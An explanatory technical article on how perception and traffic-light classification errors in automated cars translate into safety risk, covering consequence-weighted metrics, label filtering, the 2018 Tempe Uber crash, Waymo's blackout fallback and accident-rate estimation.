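In one example, a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. It would cause a crash if it turned when an oncoming vehicle was too close, which might happen if its detector overlooked that vehicle or misjudged its position for several frames. Engineers first define the error in a single frame, such as overlooking an object within 20 metres, and then define a sequence of frames, such as one in which that error occurs in at least 30% of them. They use analysis and experiments to determine which sequences are dangerous.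 If the oncoming vehicle is faster, a sequence with fewer missed frames may be dangerous.

The patterns are part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each step. Salay and colleagues acknowledge that many harmless errors can make a system perform badly, but their safety argument covers only the hazardous ones. To test a detector for the left turn in rain, engineers would collect frames from such turns in rain and count only errors that belong to the pattern. If 10 of 1,000 frames contained one, the rate would be 1%. The upper limit of the researchers' 99% confidence interval would be:

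0.01 + 2.58 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) = 0.018, or 1.8%

This assumes that the frames are a representative sample and do not all come from a few turns.

Before engineers treat the remaining errors as harmless, they have to show that each pattern includes every error sequence that could cause a crash in its scenario. They could, for instance, simulate many drives and check that all the crashes fit the pattern. A pattern that also includes some harmless errors is less precise but still safe to use.

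The argument also needs an allowance for crashes that fit none of the patterns. An American catalogue of pre-crash situations accounts for 99.4% of reported crashes involving light vehicles, and Salay and colleagues suggest basing the allowance on the other 0.6%. This works only if automated cars crash in the same kinds of situation as human drivers, and a car that stops suddenly because of a false "red" may crash in situations the catalogue leaves out.

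### Metrics that weight errors by their consequences

The most direct way to test whether an error changes a manoeuvre is to run the planner on both the true scene and the reported one. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* mentions an earlier metric, PKL, that measures how far planned paths diverge. Other metrics replace the planner with simpler calculations.

*Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Knoll and Liao, 2021) considers networks that label every pixel of an image. With the paper's example camera, one pixel covers less than a centimetre of an object 50 metres away, so a single wrong pixel may not matter. Of three images with five wrong pixels each, the error is least critical in the one where the pixels are scattered, worse where they are clustered, and worst where the cluster lies in the car's path. Wrong pixels along the edge of an object may be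 harmless if the planner leaves enough room around it.

*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, published in March 2026, rates an overlooked object by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid it, allowing 0.3 seconds to react. The researchers calculate this for each frame in which the detector overlooks the object, then take the highest value. They rate the error safe below 2 m/s² and critical from 4 m/s². They score a false detection by the total speed the car would lose by braking for something that isn't there. One false detection lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed the car by 7.2 m/s, or 26 km/h.

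The researchers tested three detectors on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and rated 70% to 84% of the missed objects safe by this measure. Even the critical ones were mostly irrelevant, because roughly 90% of the critical missed cars were off the vehicle's path, typically by more than 20 metres. Across the three detectors, 2,379 of 10,671 missed cars were critical, so about 240, or 2% of all missed cars, were both critical and on the path.

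The irrelevant cases come from the preliminary collision check, which determines whether two vehicles could meet if they accelerated, braked or swerved within set limits. It ignores lanes and traffic rules, so it can include a car on the opposite side of the road. With a stricter check, which follows only one predicted path for each vehicle, the number of critical misses among cars and trucks fell from 2,946 to 47. However, the stricter check can overlook collisions that would result from a later change of direction. Because the two results differ so much, neither is a reliable count of dangerous errors. The researchers recommend their metrics for finding cases to investigate, not for certifying safety.

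The ratings can also be too low. In a recording from another collection, a detector missed a vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. The braking demand peaked at 2.4 m/s², which is rated only "moderate", and then fell as both vehicles slowed to a stop. But a car relying on that detector might not have slowed down, and would then have needed to brake much harder.

In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) score object and lane detection together, from 0 to 1. For each object, they multiply the likely injuries by how critical it is to detect the object, which they judge mainly from the time until a collision or close encounter. The worst case then counts 16 times as much as an ordinary one, and the second worst counts 4 times as much. They tested the score on 159 simulated accidents from the DeepAccident dataset, using artificial detectors whose errors they could control.

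The usual accuracy measure for object detection, F1, averaged 0.974, while the safety score for objects averaged 0.697. The scales measure different things, so the gap between the averages means little. In one case, as a car approached a junction, its detector missed a vehicle coming from the left that was about to hit it. Over 28 frames the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector found most of the other vehicles. The two measures agreed in most scenarios, however.

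### Do component tests predict driving failures?

If many errors have no effect on driving, a classifier's test score may be a poor guide to how well the car drives. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) applied 32 kinds of image perturbation at the component level and the system level. The component was SegFormer, a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. Its score, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, was 0.66 on unaltered images. At the system level, a different network, DAVE-2, controlled a car's steering and speed in two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car. Without perturbations, it completed every road.

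The researchers used five strengths of each perturbation, stopping just before they themselves could no longer understand the scene. With ten roads, this gave 50 drives per perturbation in each simulator. Some of the results were:

| Perturbation | Component score | Drives completed, Udacity | Drives completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
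| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |
| False colour | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |

Impulse noise lowered the component score by more than a third but hardly affected the driving. Changing the contrast did not affect the component score, but the car failed to complete almost half its drives in Donkey Car.

Lambertenghi and colleagues did not calculate how well the component score predicted the completion rate, but their published averages for the perturbations tested at both levels give a correlation of 0.09 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car. Both are close to zero, so the component score did not help predict which perturbations would make the car fail.

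DAVE-2 never received SegFormer's labels, so this result does not show that a component's errors are harmless to the car that uses it. The two networks do different jobs and may have different weaknesses. Even when the driving task was the same, completion rates in the two simulators had a correlation of only 0.30 across the same perturbations. A direct test would put one classifier in a vehicle, perturb its input, and record both its labels and the resulting manoeuvres.

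A failed drive is also not always dangerous. With increased colour saturation, the car failed 27 of 50 drives in Donkey Car, all by exceeding the 200-second limit rather than by leaving the road.

### A new planner can change the verdict

The distance test depends on how much distance a particular planner requires, so changing the planner can change whether an error is safety-relevant. If an update lets the planner rely on the car braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the required distance in the example falls from 40.4 to 22.0 metres. The error that made a real 35 metres look like 45 is then no longer safety-relevant, because both are more than 22.0 metres.

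If the planner assumes that the car ahead could stop instantly, the required distance rises to 65.4 metres, and mistaking 60 metres for 90, which was harmless before, becomes safety-relevant. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption as too cautious for normal traffic, but they expect the braking values to differ between dry, wet and icy roads, so rain alone can change which errors are safety-relevant.

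Engineers can deal with this by recording every error, along with the true situation, and repeating the calculation after each update. They can't do this if they have already discarded the harmless errors, as Weast's definition would allow.

Harmless errors are also evidence about the classifier. Suppose it reads a red left-turn signal as green while the car is going straight on. The car does nothing wrong, but at the next junction, perhaps in the same low sun, the same weakness may cause the classifier to misread the signal for the car's own lane, which could change what the car does.

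How well one error predicts later ones depends on its cause. Salay and colleagues treat position errors caused by rain as independent from one frame to the next, whereas errors caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface recur while that car is in view. For the left-turn signal, engineers would want to know whether a passing flash of light or the design of the lamp caused the wrong label.

### A red light read as green

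Metrics that use distance and braking don't score a misread traffic light, because it isn't an obstacle. The effort-based metric needs an obstacle to brake for. Gamerdinger and colleagues' score covers objects and lanes, and they leave even traffic signs to future work. A rule that gives extra weight to pixels in the car's path would give little weight to a signal hanging above it, unless engineers marked that area as important too.

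RSS handles traffic lights indirectly, by giving the route with the green light priority over the route with the red one. Suppose an automated car and a van approach a junction at right angles, both at 14 m/s (50 km/h). The car's light is red and the van's is green. With the same response time and braking values as before, each vehicle needs 35.4 metres to stop.

While both are 40 metres away, either can still stop. Once they are closer than 35.4 metres, the situation becomes dangerous, and RSS requires the car to brake because it doesn't have priority. If the classifier has mislabelled the car's red light as green, the planner assigns this duty to the van instead. But the van's driver has a green light, so neither vehicle brakes.

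The error has changed what the car does, even though its sensors may have located the van accurately. It has the same effect as a safety-critical miss, though it doesn't quite fit the definition, because the planner detects the danger but wrongly predicts which vehicle will respond.

The car may still avoid the crash. RSS also requires a vehicle to avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another, whoever is at fault. Half a second after the van should have started to respond, the car is still about 28 metres from the junction. Braking at 8 m/s², it needs 12 metres to stop, or 19 if it starts braking half a second later. But if a building hides the van, RSS lets the car assume that hidden vehicles approach at a reasonable speed, which depends on who has priority. If the car has the priority wrong, it may not allow for a van coming through at full speed.

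If the van were gone and the junction empty, the same classifier error would still send the car through the red light, but no other vehicle would be too close and no emergency manoeuvre would be necessary. Weast would not call the error a sensing failure if compliance with RSS were the only criterion. The error would not be safety-relevant under Oboril and colleagues' definition, and it would fall outside Salay and colleagues' example argument, which covers only crashes.

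Stopping at a red light is itself a required response. Weast distinguishes explicit traffic rules, such as obeying stop signs, from the implicit rules that RSS formalises, such as keeping a safe distance. A planner has to follow both. Autoware's planner, for example, generates a stop point even when there is no cross traffic, so the wrong label can change the manoeuvre even at an empty junction. The comparison of action scores by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would give the same result if the scores rewarded stopping at the line.

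This version of the test suits traffic lights better. The car has to choose its manoeuvre before it can be sure that nobody is coming, and a verdict that depends on who happened to be crossing partly measures luck. The drawback is that the test treats running the light at an empty junction the same as running it in front of a van, so engineers need a separate measure of how much worse the second error is.

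The test still excludes many wrong labels. If cars are already stopped at a red light, the vehicle has to stop behind them even if it reads the light as green. If the vehicle is far enough away to stop comfortably for yellow, confusing yellow with red makes no difference.

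## How should downstream software treat a label that keeps changing?

Software can also react badly to the change of label itself, even if the planner could have handled each label on its own. The best-documented case is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph (20 metres per second), with an Uber operator in the driver's seat to supervise it.

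### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists the label and predicted path each time either changed:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
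| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane, fully in its way |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. It used "other" for objects it could not identify.

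To predict where an object would go, the software combined its earlier positions with a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. But whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. One position doesn't give a speed or a direction, so the prediction went back to "static". If the new label lasted a few tenths of a second, the software predicted movement along the lane until the next label change reset the prediction. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

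All this time the woman was walking across the road. The software first placed her partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact. By then, at an ordinary pace of 1.4 metres per second, she would have walked more than 5 metres since the first detection. The software then planned to steer around her, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

The software now classed the situation as an emergency, which meant that avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second to check that the hazard was real and to give the operator time to take over. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car travelled about 19 metres during the pause. Braking within the limits could no longer prevent the crash, so the software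 sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, as designed. The operator took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Under the same limits, stopping completely from 20 metres per second takes about 42 metres if braking increases at 5 m/s³ until it reaches 7 m/s² and then stays there. The car therefore needed a correct prediction about 2.1 seconds before impact. At that time, the label was "bicycle" and the predicted path ran along the neighbouring lane.

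### What else went wrong

The label changes only partly explain the collision. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the automated system because her mobile phone distracted her. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or at least reduce the force of the impact.

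The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to counter the complacency that comes from watching a machine drive. It said the crash also happened partly because the pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk, and because Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee such tests.

Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of 20, because slowing the car gave her time to get clear. In the other three, the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph.

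Even a steady label might have led to the wrong prediction. If the software had labelled her a bicycle throughout, it would have kept her earlier positions but still assigned her the goal of riding along the lane. Uber had not designed the software to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although the software could predict such a path from someone's speed if it labelled them a pedestrian continuously.

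### Would keeping her earlier positions have helped?

After the crash, Uber changed the software to use all of an object's earlier positions even if the object's label changed. Uber also made the software allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, removed the one-second pause, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

Uber then ran a September 2018 version of its software on a simulation of the crash. According to the NTSB, this version labelled the woman a pedestrian when she was 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began to brake more than 4 seconds before that impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

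Uber ran this test itself and changed several things at once. Because the new software got the label right, the test provides little evidence of how well the software would have handled the original sequence of wrong labels. Engineers could test that directly by replaying the original labels and positions and changing only the rule about earlier positions.

There is a good case for that rule even without such a test, because the software could have used the woman's motion without labeling her correctly. The lidar measured her position regardless of the label, and two positions with the time between them give a speed and a direction.

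A changed label can mean that the software has confused two objects, which would make the old positions misleading. But location is a better check for this than the label. *Zeus* (2020) describes a University of Toronto car that twice won a student competition. The car's software matches new detections to known objects by distance alone. It assumes that a pedestrian moves at no more than 5 metres per second, or half a metre in a tenth of a second. It considers only detections within that distance and picks the nearest one.

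The car treats road signs similarly. It tracks each one as a generic "sign", stores its last ten labels and reports the most common. If the label switches between two speed limits, the software still tracks a single sign and its position.

The planner still needs a label to predict what an object might do next. While the label keeps changing, the planner can plan for the worst plausible behaviour under any of the candidate labels, as Weast proposed. Uber's software did almost the opposite by predicting that an unknown object would stay where it was.

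### How many frames should agree?

Weast asks whether a sensor has failed if it identifies an object correctly in 59 frames out of 60. A traffic light doesn't move, so the useful history is the sequence of its labels. Software can filter out a single wrong label by accepting a new colour only after several frames in a row agree.

How well this works depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose that a classifier calls a red light green in 1% of frames. This is an invented rate, though it is similar to the total red-green confusion of the colour rule in *AnchorReasoning*. If each frame's error is independent of the last, the chance that three given frames are all wrong is:

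0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one in a million

Under steady glare, however, a classifier that gets one frame wrong will probably get the next one wrong too. If another wrong frame follows 90% of the time, the chance is:

0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0081, or 0.81%

That is 8,100 times higher, although the classifier is wrong in 1% of frames in both cases. Requiring more frames helps enormously with independent errors and very little with persistent ones:

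| Frames that must agree | Chance all are wrong, independent errors | Chance all are wrong, persistent errors | Added delay at ten frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1% | None |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 1 in a million | 0.81% | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 0.66% | 0.4 s |

To reduce persistent errors to one in a million, the software would have to wait for 89 frames in a row. That would cause a delay of 8.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 120 metres. These chances also apply to only one particular set of frames. An approach to a junction contains many sets, so the chance of an error somewhere in the approach is higher.

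In *aUToLights*, Wu, Amenta and colleagues (2023) describe a later traffic-light system from the University of Toronto that starts tracking a light after two consecutive detections. They assume that false detections are unlikely to recur in the same place. This assumption is reasonable for random noise but less so for a reflection, which can stay in almost the same place for many frames.

Engineers can measure persistence by counting how often one misclassified frame follows another in recorded drives. They should do this separately for low sun, rain and other conditions, because an average over all weather could hide long runs of errors in one condition. Voting between several classifiers also fails if glare causes them all to make the same error.

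A second signal at the same junction may help more. The Toronto car in *Zeus* proceeds only if it detects every relevant light as green, so glare on one light is harmless if the car correctly detects another as red.

### Weighing each frame as evidence

Wu and colleagues use a hidden Markov model instead of counting frames. The model keeps a probability for each possible state of the light. At each new frame, it updates these probabilities, first to account for the chance that the light has just changed, then to account for the classifier's output. The chance of each change is based on the order in which real signals change colour. The model also uses the classifier's confidence, so a low-confidence "green" has less effect than a high-confidence one.

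Suppose a red light lasts 30 seconds on average, or 300 frames, and the classifier misreads 1% of frames. After a long run of correct "red" labels, it returns "green" three times. The model's probability that the light is green rises to 25% after the first frame, 97% after the second and 99.97% after the third. The first "green" is not convincing because the light rarely changes in any given frame, but a second "green" makes an isolated mistake unlikely.

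But this calculation treats every frame as independent evidence. If a wrong label is followed by another wrong label 90% of the time, the second and third frames add almost no information, and the chance that the light is still red after three "green" labels is about 20%. With the error weights used earlier, a car should stop if that chance is above 4.8%, so driving on would be a serious mistake. The model could account for this persistence only if engineers have measured it.

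Another option is a neural network that learns how to combine the frames. Fan and colleagues built one and found that such networks did significantly better than single-frame ones. Engineers can't work out this kind of network's delay from the number of frames required, so they have to measure how quickly the output follows a real change.

### Reacting late to a real red

Every filter that ignores brief errors also ignores the first moments of a real change. Wu and colleagues point this out for a common filter that reports the most frequent label among the last N frames. After a traffic light changes, this filter keeps reporting the old colour until about N/2 frames show the new one. In their example, a red light turns green, so the car only sets off late. If the light turns red instead, the car keeps going during the delay. With N = 10 at ten frames per second, the delay is about half a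 second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres.

A yellow light usually gives a few seconds' warning, so a short delay matters little if the car has had a clear view of the light all along. It matters more when a lorry moves aside and reveals a red light close ahead. With the response time and braking values from the earlier junction example, a car at 50 km/h needs 35.4 metres to stop. Waiting for two further frames delays braking by 0.2 seconds, which adds at least 2.8 metres to that distance.

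The software can avoid much of this problem by demanding more evidence for green than for red. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (2025) describes a filter that uses the last three frames. The newest has a weight of 3, the one before it 2 and the oldest 1. Each state also has a score for how critical it is: 3 for red, 2 for green, 1 for yellow and 0 if the system detects no light. If each frame contributes its weight multiplied by the score of its label, the filter works like this:

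| Last three labels, oldest first | Totals | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Red, red, green | Red 9, green 6 | Red |
| Red, green, green | Red 3, green 10 | Green |
| Green, green, red | Green 6, red 9 | Red |
| Green, green, yellow | Green 6, yellow 3 | Green |
| Green, none, none | Green 2, none 0 | Green |

One red frame is enough to change the output from green to red, while the opposite change takes two frames. The score for yellow is harder to justify. It is lower than the score for green, so the first yellow frame has no effect, even though yellow is the driver's warning to stop.

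Braking hard at every red frame would endanger the traffic behind. If the classifier calls a green light red in 1% of frames and the errors are independent, a car that processes ten frames per second will see a false red about once every ten seconds. The car could instead ease off the accelerator at the first red frame and brake only if the next frames agree. This would delay braking only slightly if the light is red and do little harm if it isn't.

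### A light that is supposed to flash

Sometimes the label keeps changing because the light itself is changing. A flashing red signal alternates between red and dark, and a filter that smooths the labels could report it as steady red or as switched off. In the United States, drivers must stop at a flashing red light but may then proceed when the way is clear, so whether the light is flashing affects what the car should do.

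*Zeus* describes a first attempt to detect flashing from the last 20 labels. If between 35% and 65% of them were red and the rest were "off", the software would treat the light as flashing. The filter couldn't recover this pattern because the team had trained the classifier only on red and green lights, and its answers for a dark lamp were close to random. A separate program for detecting dark lamps worked poorly in changing light, so the team left it out of the competition. They concluded that "off" should have been one of the labels in training.

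### How long can an old label stay valid?

When the classifier can't read a light, the software can keep using the last colour detected. The final step in Apollo's documented system, the "reviser", does this. When the current state is black or unknown, it reports the saved state if that state had been certain for some time. It also changes any yellow that follows red back to red until it detects green, because yellow comes only after green and before red on the signals it is designed for.

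These rules don't protect the car against a confident mistake. If the classifier returns "green" for a red light, the reviser saves the label and passes it on at once. The saved state also doesn't help if the detector misses the light, because the software then skips the reviser.

Keeping an old "red" label is much safer than keeping an old "green" one. If a lorry blocks the view of a red light, the worst result of keeping "red" is usually an unnecessary wait, but a green light may have turned red behind the lorry. Wu and colleagues discard a light's state after it has gone unseen for 15 frames, or 1.5 seconds at ten frames per second. Yellow typically lasts at least three seconds, so a light correctly labelled green 1.5 seconds ago may now be yellow but should not yet be red. After five seconds, it could be red. The limit therefore has to be shorter than the yellow phase, by enough time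 for the car to respond.

### Treating a missing light as red

A map lets the software detect when an expected traffic light is missing from the camera's detections. *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (2019) describes a research car, IARA, that starts looking for a mapped light from 100 metres away. The software projects a 1.5-metre sphere around the light's mapped position into the camera image and ignores any detection outside it. If no detection is left, it sets the state to "off" and slows the car, stopping if necessary, as it would for red.

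The car in *Zeus* goes further and assumes every light is red until it detects green, a rule the paper calls "a very cautious approach". A missed detection therefore can't send the car through a junction, but a false "green" still can. The car stopped at every red light in the competition.

The software needs a way to drop the cautious assumption, or a car could wait forever at a light that no longer exists. The *Zeus* team added a timer that let the car continue after 60 seconds. They credit such rules of thumb with helping them win, but a real red light on a public road can last longer than 60 seconds.

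Map errors make the choice harder, because the camera detects no light whether workers have removed it or a lorry is hiding it. Wu and colleagues start tracking a mapped light only after the system has detected it, which protects the car from outdated map entries. The planner then needs its own rule for approaching a junction where the map shows a light but the camera hasn't detected one.

### When a whole fleet becomes cautious at once

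A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 tested a cautious fallback on a large scale. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that traffic lights failed across a third of the city and that many Waymo taxis stopped where they were or pulled over. Some blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended its service until the following evening.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars were designed to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns, rather than as a permanent red light. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but occasionally a car would request confirmation that its choice was safe. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited so long that they added to the congestion.

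The company had introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. As with the frames under steady glare, a shared cause made events that were normally spread out happen together. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society adds that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving them in a particular order. A fallback that is safe for one car can cause problems when hundreds of cars use it in the same streets.

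Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That helps the software distinguish a dead signal from one it has failed to read, but it doesn't settle who has priority when a police officer is directing traffic. In November 2026 Waymo recalled its robotaxis to update their software. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports that this was partly because they had trouble at junctions where people were directing traffic by hand. An officer may wave a car through a red light or hold it back at a green one, and the car should then obey the officer even if it has read the light correctly.

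## How do label errors add up to an accident rate?

Oboril and colleagues estimate how many accidents a classifier will cause over a year of driving. They multiply how often it makes dangerous errors by how often the car is somewhere such an error could lead to a crash.

### Error rate times exposure

Their model starts with safety-relevant errors, which are those that change the planner's safety decision. It multiplies the hourly rate of these errors by the exposure, the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. Misses and false alarms are dangerous in different traffic, so the model calculates them separately and adds the results:

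accident rate = misses per hour × exposure to misses + false alarms per hour × exposure to false alarms

Dividing 1 by this rate gives the average time between collisions.

Oboril and colleagues designed the model for obstacles, but it also works for traffic lights. Suppose that a car meets ten red lights and ten green ones an hour with no vehicle in front of it. It drives through one red light in 100,000 because it misreads the colour, and 20% of those mistakes end in a collision. It brakes for one green light in 1,000, and one in 1,000 of those stops ends with a car hitting it from behind. With these invented numbers, the rates are:

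| Error | Errors per hour | Exposure | Collisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red read as green | 0.0001 | 20% | 0.00002 |
| Green read as red | 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.00001 |

The total is 0.00003 collisions per hour, or about one every 33,000 hours. Needless stops are 100 times as common as missed red lights but cause half as many collisions.

Oboril and colleagues count only severe collisions, roughly those in which the two vehicles' speeds differ by more than 30 km/h.

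### Exposure on German motorways

The researchers calculated exposure from HighD, a collection of 150 hours of drone recordings of German motorway traffic. They considered only cars following other cars, and only misses, because false alarms had to last more than a second to have serious consequences in this traffic. They counted a situation as dangerous if the car ahead was braking, or if the car behind could reach it in less than five seconds:

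| Speed | Share of driving time | Car ahead slows down | Car ahead speeds up but is too close | Car ahead keeps its speed but is too close | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 2.8% | 0.1% | 27.9% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 2.3% | 0.4% | 8.8% | 11.5% |

Weighting each exposure by its share of driving time gives the overall figure:

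0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 = 0.199

A car is therefore in a dangerous situation about a fifth of the time. The paper's table of required error rates matches an overall exposure of 0.199. In one place the paper gives the overall exposure as 0.176, which is the figure for the middle speed range.

German motorways had 19,980 accidents with severe or fatal injuries in 2019, over 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is about one accident every 130,000 hours. With an exposure of 0.199, an automated car would match this rate if it made about one severe miss every 26,000 hours.

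### Seventeen frames or three events

Oboril and colleagues then tried the model on a real detector, PointPillars, which finds objects in lidar data. They could find no public motorway dataset that was large enough, so they used 1.4 hours (5,040 seconds) of recordings released by the company Lyft. In 17 frames, the detector missed an object in a way that could lead to a severe collision. This is 12.1 frames per hour, although the paper prints it as 12.1 errors per second. The collision rate is then:

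12.1 × 0.199 = 2.4 per hour, or one every 0.4 hours

But the 17 frames came from only three events. In each event, the detector missed an object for several frames. Counting events instead of frames gives 2.1 errors per hour and one collision every 2.3 hours, an interval almost six times as long as the one from counting frames.

Counting frames makes the result depend on the frame rate. The Lyft data has five frames per second. At ten, the same three events would have covered about 34 frames, and the predicted time between collisions would have halved. This method also treats each frame as a new chance to crash, even though a car that overlooks a vehicle for a second can hit it only once.

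Counting events leaves out duration, so a miss of a fifth of a second counts as much as one of ten seconds. Oboril and colleagues compare one miss of 500 frames with 100 misses of five frames each. Both cases have 500 bad frames, but the second has 100 times as many events. The single long miss could easily be more dangerous, because the car has less chance to recover and traffic may become dangerous while the miss lasts. Oboril and colleagues plan to add duration to their model. The misperception patterns that Salay and colleagues proposed suggest another solution, which is to count only sequences of errors that could cause a crash. For a traffic light, the simplest unit to count is one approach to the junction, because the car either enters on red or doesn't.

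The estimate is also based on only three events. If they occurred independently, the 95% confidence interval for the average time between collisions runs from about 0.8 to 11 hours.

All these figures are far below the 130,000 hours for human drivers, but they don't describe any deployed car. PointPillars is an academic detector that found about 90% of objects using lidar alone, while a real vehicle would combine several sensors. The calculation also assumes that every missed vehicle is stationary, that the car is driving at the speed limit, and that a single missed frame in a dangerous situation causes a collision. A car five seconds behind another would normally have time to recover from a missed frame.

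### When rain raises both numbers

The model treats errors and dangerous situations as independent, but some conditions can make both more likely. Rain obscures traffic lights and lengthens stopping distances. Low sun can dazzle both the camera and a driver on the crossing road who might otherwise have braked in time.

An invented example shows the effect on the accident rate:

| Weather | Share of driving time | Errors per 1,000 hours | Exposure | Collisions per 1,000 hours |
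|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| Rain | 10% | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Average | | 10.9 | 13% | 4.09 |

Multiplying the average error rate by the average exposure gives 10.9 × 0.13 = 1.42 collisions per 1,000 hours, but the true rate is 4.09, almost three times as high. The difference is the covariance, which measures how much errors and exposure rise together.

The gap can be much larger. If all the errors and all the dangerous situations occurred in the same 1% of driving time, and were independent within it, multiplying the averages would underestimate the accident rate by a factor of 100. Multiplying the averages can also overestimate the rate. For example, thick fog may make errors more common but reduce exposure if most people stay at home.

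Oboril and colleagues' full model can calculate the rate separately for different driving conditions and then add up the results. Separating rain from clear weather would remove the bias in this example. But they also suggest using fewer categories when data is scarce, such as not distinguishing between day and night. That makes each estimate more reliable but brings the bias back if darkness raises both errors and exposure. A safer shortcut is to use the highest exposure for all conditions. In the example, this gives 10.9 × 0.4 = 4.36 collisions per 1,000 hours, slightly above the true rate.

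### How many crash-free hours are enough?

Engineers could avoid the model by counting crashes on the road, which works well for common crashes. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), an independent study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 crashes where human drivers would have had 203, a gap too large to be due to chance.

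Serious crashes are harder to measure. If a car has a fatal accident once in a million hours on average, it still has a 37% chance of driving a million hours without one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use a similar calculation to argue that such a record can't distinguish this car from one that never has accidents. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for the amount of accident-free driving needed to show that the accident rate is below p:

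driving needed = −ln(α) / p

Here α is the accepted chance of passing a system whose rate is p or higher. For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the formula gives about 3/p:

| Claim | Accident-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| At most one severe motorway accident in 130,000 hours | 390,000 |
| At most one fatal accident in a million hours | 3 million |
| At most one fatal accident in a billion hours | 3 billion |

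Waymo's record in Atlanta is an example of the problem. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as saying that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over the same miles, while its cars had none. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a 30% chance of having none. The evidence from all cities together is much stronger. Waymo (2026) estimates that its cars were in 47 fewer such crashes than human drivers would have been. Quartz (2026) reports a reduction of 94%, but notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

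By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a fatal accident rate of one in a billion hours, a thousand times lower than their estimate for human drivers. At their assumed average of 30 mph, 3 billion hours is 90 billion miles, which would take Waymo more than 400 years at its current 4 million miles a week. They point out that any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again. A crash record for the whole car also doesn't show how much of the risk comes from misread traffic lights.

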